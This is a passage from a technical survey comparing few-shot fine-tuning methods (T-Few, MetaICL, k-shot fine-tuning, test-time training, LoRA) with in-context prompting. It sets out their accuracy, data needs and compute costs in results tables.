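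where c runs over all the candidates. Suppose that a one-token answer has probability 0.10, and that a three-token answer has probability 0.40 for each token. The longer answer has a total probability of only 0.064, so a plain comparison favours the short one, but the average per token favours the long one.

The recipe adds the three losses without weighting them, since a task with 50 examples has no spare data for tuning the weights. When the whole 3-billion-parameter T0 model was trained, the two extra losses raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3%.

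### T-Few against GPT-3

Liu and colleagues compared T-Few with few-shot prompting on nine datasets that were left out of T0's training. The table gives median accuracy and their compute estimates, in units of 10^12 operations. T5+LM is the model that T0 started from.

| Method | Accuracy | Operations per prediction | Training on the task | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few, 11B | 72.4% | 1.1 | 27,000 | 4.2 MB |
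| T0, zero-shot, 11B | 66.9% | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| T5+LM, few-shot, 11B | 49.6% | 45 | 0 | 16 kB |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 6.7B | 57.2% | 54 | 0 | 16 kB |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 13B | 60.3% | 100 | 0 | 16 kB |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 175B | 66.6% | 1,400 | 0 | 16 kB |

T0 matched the largest GPT-3 without seeing any labelled examples of the task. T-Few, which fine-tunes T0 on labelled examples, scored 5.5 points higher than T0 and 5.8 points higher than GPT-3.

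Liu and colleagues also entered T-Few in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 real-world classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test labels. It scored 75.8%, above the human baseline of 73.5% and GPT-3's 62.7%. This is better evidence that the recipe transfers, because nobody could adjust it to the test data.

The training takes about half an hour on one A100 GPU, at a cost of about $2 in 2022. It uses as many operations as 20 few-shot predictions with the largest GPT-3. The vectors for 10,000 tasks would take up about as much disk space as T0. Memory use depends mostly on the size of the model, and training fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

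These figures exclude the multi-task training that T-Few builds on. By the rule of thumb used earlier, T0's final training run took about 30,000 times as many operations as one T-Few run. Liu and colleagues also trained the (IA)³ vectors on T0's task mixture before using them on a new task. This ran for 100,000 steps of 16 sequences each, 200 times as many sequences as the tuning on the target task, and raised the smaller model's accuracy from 64.6% to 65.8%.

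The break-even point against the largest GPT-3 therefore depends on who pays for T0:

| What the user pays for | GPT-3 reads the demonstrations every time | GPT-3 caches them |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the target task | 19 predictions | 780 predictions |
| T0's final training run as well | 570,000 predictions | 24 million predictions |

Anyone can download T0, so the upper row applies to most users. The lower row applies to someone who must first build a model like T0, for instance because none exists for their language.

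### Fine-tuning after meta-training

In the MetaICL experiments, Min and colleagues also fine-tuned both the original GPT-2 Large and a meta-trained version on the 16 examples that the other methods received as demonstrations. The table averages results over the seven splits of training and test tasks, except that the middle column leaves out the natural language inference split, which favours meta-training most.

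| Method | Average | Average without NLI | Worst of five sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel prompting, untrained | 43.2 | 43.8 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 16 examples | 47.2 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| Channel MetaICL, no weight updates on the task | 49.1 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Meta-training, then fine-tuning on 16 examples | 50.8 | 49.8 | 45.3 |

One meta-training run of Channel MetaICL did about as well as fine-tuning separately on each test task. Its 1.9-point lead came mostly from natural language inference. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of examples, losing 2 points with an unlucky set of 16 while fine-tuning lost 6.

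Meta-training followed by fine-tuning on the target task gave the best average, so the two methods partly complement each other. Meta-training first raised the fine-tuned score by 3 to 13 points on four splits. On the other three, where meta-training had left out classification, question answering or paraphrase detection, the change was between −1.0 and +0.5. Fine-tuning a meta-trained model also made it more sensitive to the choice of examples than Channel MetaICL was. A user with only 16 examples cannot tell whether they are a good set, and may reasonably prefer Channel MetaICL despite its lower average.

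### Fine-tuning in k-shot format

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning and in-context learning on a single task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They fine-tuned each model only on the target task, placing other examples of that task before each training example as demonstrations. The loss covers every answer in the sequence. The tuned model also receives demonstrations at test time, so the method is MetaICL's format with one task instead of many.

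The experiments used Gemma 2, a family of open models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each task had 100 examples set aside for testing, which left about 150 for most tasks. The prompting column shows the best result from 1 to 100 demonstrations.

| Model | Labelled examples | Prompting | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning in k-shot format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
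| 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 2B | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9B | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27B | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, plain fine-tuning was worse than prompting at every model size. With 150 it was clearly better, because prompting gained nothing from the extra examples. Fine-tuning in k-shot format, with demonstrations in each training prompt, did best in all six comparisons, and the tuned 9-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 27-billion one. With only 3 to 5 training examples, k-shot fine-tuning did about as well as prompting. One demonstration per training prompt provided most of the benefit, and using more than about five added nothing.

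Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting shrinks as models grow. With 30 examples, it was 18 points at 2 billion parameters, 12 at 9 billion and 8 at 27 billion. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024, scored 72.8 when prompted with 30 examples, slightly above the best tuned model. With 150 examples it scored 76.6, below the best tuned model.

The comparison also puts prompting at a disadvantage, because Bornschein and colleagues wrote no task instructions and had the models answer without writing out their reasoning. Even after tuning, the models solved only about 5% of two-step arithmetic problems, which are much easier when worked through step by step.

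The size of the gain also depended on the task:

- **Running parity.** The model reads 20 zeros and ones and must say after each digit whether the count of ones so far is even or odd. With prompting, the 27-billion-parameter model got barely 2% of sequences right, even with 300 demonstrations. Plain fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples and k-shot fine-tuning with about 30.
- **Flipped labels.** On a navigation task where "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, prompting failed badly and k-shot fine-tuning did much better. An instruction that explained the swap helped the tuned models further.
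- **Translation.** K-shot fine-tuning improved translation from English into Kurdish and Bemba only marginally. Both kinds of fine-tuning made translation into English slightly worse.

Bornschein and colleagues also used the 11 classification datasets from the symbol-tuning study, most with only 50 labelled examples. K-shot fine-tuning scored 84.3, 85.1 and 86.4 at the three model sizes, while prompting scored 74.9, 82.1 and 82.5. The symbol-tuned 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM had scored 84.4, so a few dozen labels from the target task can make up for a very large difference in model size. The fine-tuned scores are probably a little too high, because the examples used to measure them were also used to help select the training settings.

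### Choosing settings without a validation set

Fine-tuning needs a learning rate and a number of passes over the data. The usual way to choose them is to hold back some labelled examples, which is wasteful when there are only 30. Bornschein and colleagues used prequential evaluation instead, in which every example is first a test question and then training data:

1. Show the model the next example without its answer, with earlier examples as demonstrations, and record whether the prediction is right.
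2. Train on that example for E passes, again with earlier examples as demonstrations.
3. Repeat until no examples are left.
4. Do this for each combination of settings, and keep the model with the best average record.

The justification comes from a basic identity of probability:

log P(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

A model that predicts each new example well from the earlier ones gives a high probability to the whole dataset.

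Bornschein and colleagues searched over three learning rates and five values of E. When they instead used one fixed setting for all tasks, plain fine-tuning lost 2 to 10 points and K-shot fine-tuning lost at most 2.7, so a user of K-shot fine-tuning could skip most of the search.

### Test-time training

Test-time training applies the same idea to even fewer examples. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned the demonstrations themselves into training data when a new task arrived. With ten demonstrations, they left out one at a time:

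exercise j = (the other nine examples, x_j) → y_j

They shuffled the nine remaining examples into many orders, trained a separate LoRA adapter for the task, and asked the test questions with all ten demonstrations in the prompt. The weight changes are temporary, so the original model is ready for the next task.

Fine-tuning on the ten examples formatted as demonstrations raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from 50.5% to 57.8%. Tuning on the same examples as plain questions and answers reached 51.5%, so most of the gain came from the demonstration format. Using a single order of the examples gave 55.7%, and counting only the last answer in the loss gave 54.4%.

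Accuracy rose by at least 2 points on 12 tasks and fell by at least 2 points on two others. The largest gains were on tasks with a fixed pattern, such as matching brackets. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions, which requires working through steps, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. A single adapter trained on the examples from all 27 tasks did better than 27 separate adapters. Training that single adapter amounts to a small meta-training run on the test tasks.

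The study's best-known result was on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and uses it to transform a coloured grid. Test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. By the paper's later version, OpenAI's o3 had reached 82.8% on the same puzzles.

### Demonstrations chosen for training

A tuned model may have to use new examples later, such as corrections from users. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that its ability to do so depends on how the training demonstrations were chosen. They tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and parsing spoken requests, then varied how closely the test demonstrations resembled the question.

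Bornschein and colleagues found that models trained with random demonstrations hardly improved when the prompt contained a nearly identical solved example. In such cases, these models did worse than models tuned without demonstrations. Models always trained with the most similar examples as demonstrations used close matches well, but they did worse when no close match existed and copied answers more readily.

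Malu and colleagues' remedy is to train on a mix of prompts with only random demonstrations, prompts with only similar ones, and prompts with one similar demonstration among random ones. This mix performed best or nearly best at every level of similarity. Someone who plans to add examples after tuning should therefore train with both similar and random demonstrations.

### LoRA against long prompts

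Comparisons of LoRA with long prompts disagree, partly because they count labelled examples differently. On detecting illegal advertising, *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.943 for Mistral with 200 demonstrations in the prompt, and 0.952 after LoRA training on 4,480 examples. It presents this as a more than 22-fold reduction in labels. But the prompts held the 200 examples most similar to each query, and finding those requires a large labelled collection. The result supports long prompts as an alternative to training, but it doesn't show that they reduce the labelling needed.

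LoRA's results with little data were probably also too low. With 280 examples, its F1 rose from 0.717 after one pass over the data to 0.854 after three, and the experiment stopped there. Bornschein and colleagues trained for up to 15 passes on fewer examples.

*An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) found that long prompts matched LoRA when Gemma 3 27B translated from English into Efik, a Nigerian language. The demonstrations were the most similar of 1,012 translated sentences, and the scores are chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

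| Model | No demonstrations | 5 | 25 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| LoRA on 250 sentences | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| LoRA on all 1,012 sentences | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

The untuned model with 25 demonstrations did slightly better than the fully tuned model with none. Combining tuning and demonstrations worked best, but tuning added less than a point once the prompt held 250 demonstrations. The choice of model mattered more than tuning or demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, scored 33.5 with five demonstrations.

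For some other tasks, tuning is clearly better. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 3 4B, using the same 64 or 128 examples for each. On two planning tasks, such as rearranging a stack of blocks, both kinds of tuning did far better than prompting. On labelling the grammar of words, prompting was best with 64 examples and about level with tuning at 128. On knowledge questions, extra examples hardly helped any method.

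Full fine-tuning also damaged the model's other abilities. After training on 64 grammar examples, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to zero, and it began to tag the words in other tasks' instructions instead of following them. LoRA avoided this with 64 examples but not with 512 or more.

Bohnet and colleagues found that LoRA failed to learn from 16 or fewer examples. Akyürek and colleagues got good results with ten, but they used a larger adapter and put demonstrations in the training prompts. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately kept to standard settings, so the failure probably came from the settings and prompt format.

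Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, blame such conflicts on unequal comparisons, in which one side gets a different model, more examples or too little training. They include T-Few's comparison with GPT-3, although GPT-3 had the advantage of size there. They tested 18 open models, which learned artificial languages from up to 1,024 example strings, either by fine-tuning or by prompting, and then had to tell correct strings from slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning was better on the language the examples came from, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. Model size affected prompting but not fine-tuning, which is consistent with the shrinking advantage in the Gemma results.

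### Choosing by examples, tasks and queries

The number of labelled examples matters most for accuracy. The table assumes that the user can tune the model.

| Labelled examples | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Put them all in the prompt | With 3 to 5 examples, k-shot tuning only matched prompting (Bornschein and colleagues) |
| 10 to 100 | Tune in k-shot format, except for translation | Gains of 7 points with 10 examples (Akyürek and colleagues) and 8 to 18 with 30 (Bornschein and colleagues) |
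| 100 to 1,000 | The same, or plain fine-tuning if prompts must be short | With 150 examples, plain fine-tuning beat prompting by 8 to 13 points (Bornschein and colleagues) |
| More than 1,000 | Plain fine-tuning, or retrieval if tuning is impractical | 200 retrieved demonstrations came within a point of LoRA on 4,480 examples (*Seeing the Unseen*) |

LoRA is a safe default in the middle rows. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, it changed k-shot tuning results by about a point at most and improved plain fine-tuning on 30 examples by 6 points. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which averaged over 10 to 20 runs per task, found that full fine-tuning beats LoRA by 0.7 to 1.9 points with more than 1,000 examples.

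Whether it makes sense to tune separately for each task depends on how many tasks there are. A T-Few run processes 1,000 × 8 × 103 = 824,000 tokens, and MetaICL's training processed at most 246 million. For models of the same size, one meta-training run therefore takes at most as much compute as tuning on about 300 tasks, or about 20 if each task needs a search over 15 settings. Tuning for each task makes sense for someone with a handful of tasks, but someone whose tasks change every day would do better with a model that adapts from its prompt, which an existing instruct model does without new training.

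The number of queries determines whether tuning saves compute. If it replaces 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens in the prompt of the same model, a T-Few run pays for itself after

3 × 824,000 / (41 × 98) ≈ 615 predictions

If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, this rises to about 6,000. Long prompts can also be slow even when cached. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that cached prompts with 150 demonstrations were still much slower than prompts with eight, probably because the model has to attend to all the stored text for each token it writes.

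K-shot tuning keeps the demonstrations in the prompt, so it saves compute only if it allows a smaller model. In Bornschein and colleagues' tests, the tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma could replace the prompted 27-billion-parameter one. For a task with 30 examples, their search over 15 settings requires 2,970 training sequences in total. If these are as long as the test prompts, the smaller model will have saved as much compute as the whole search used after about 4,500 predictions.
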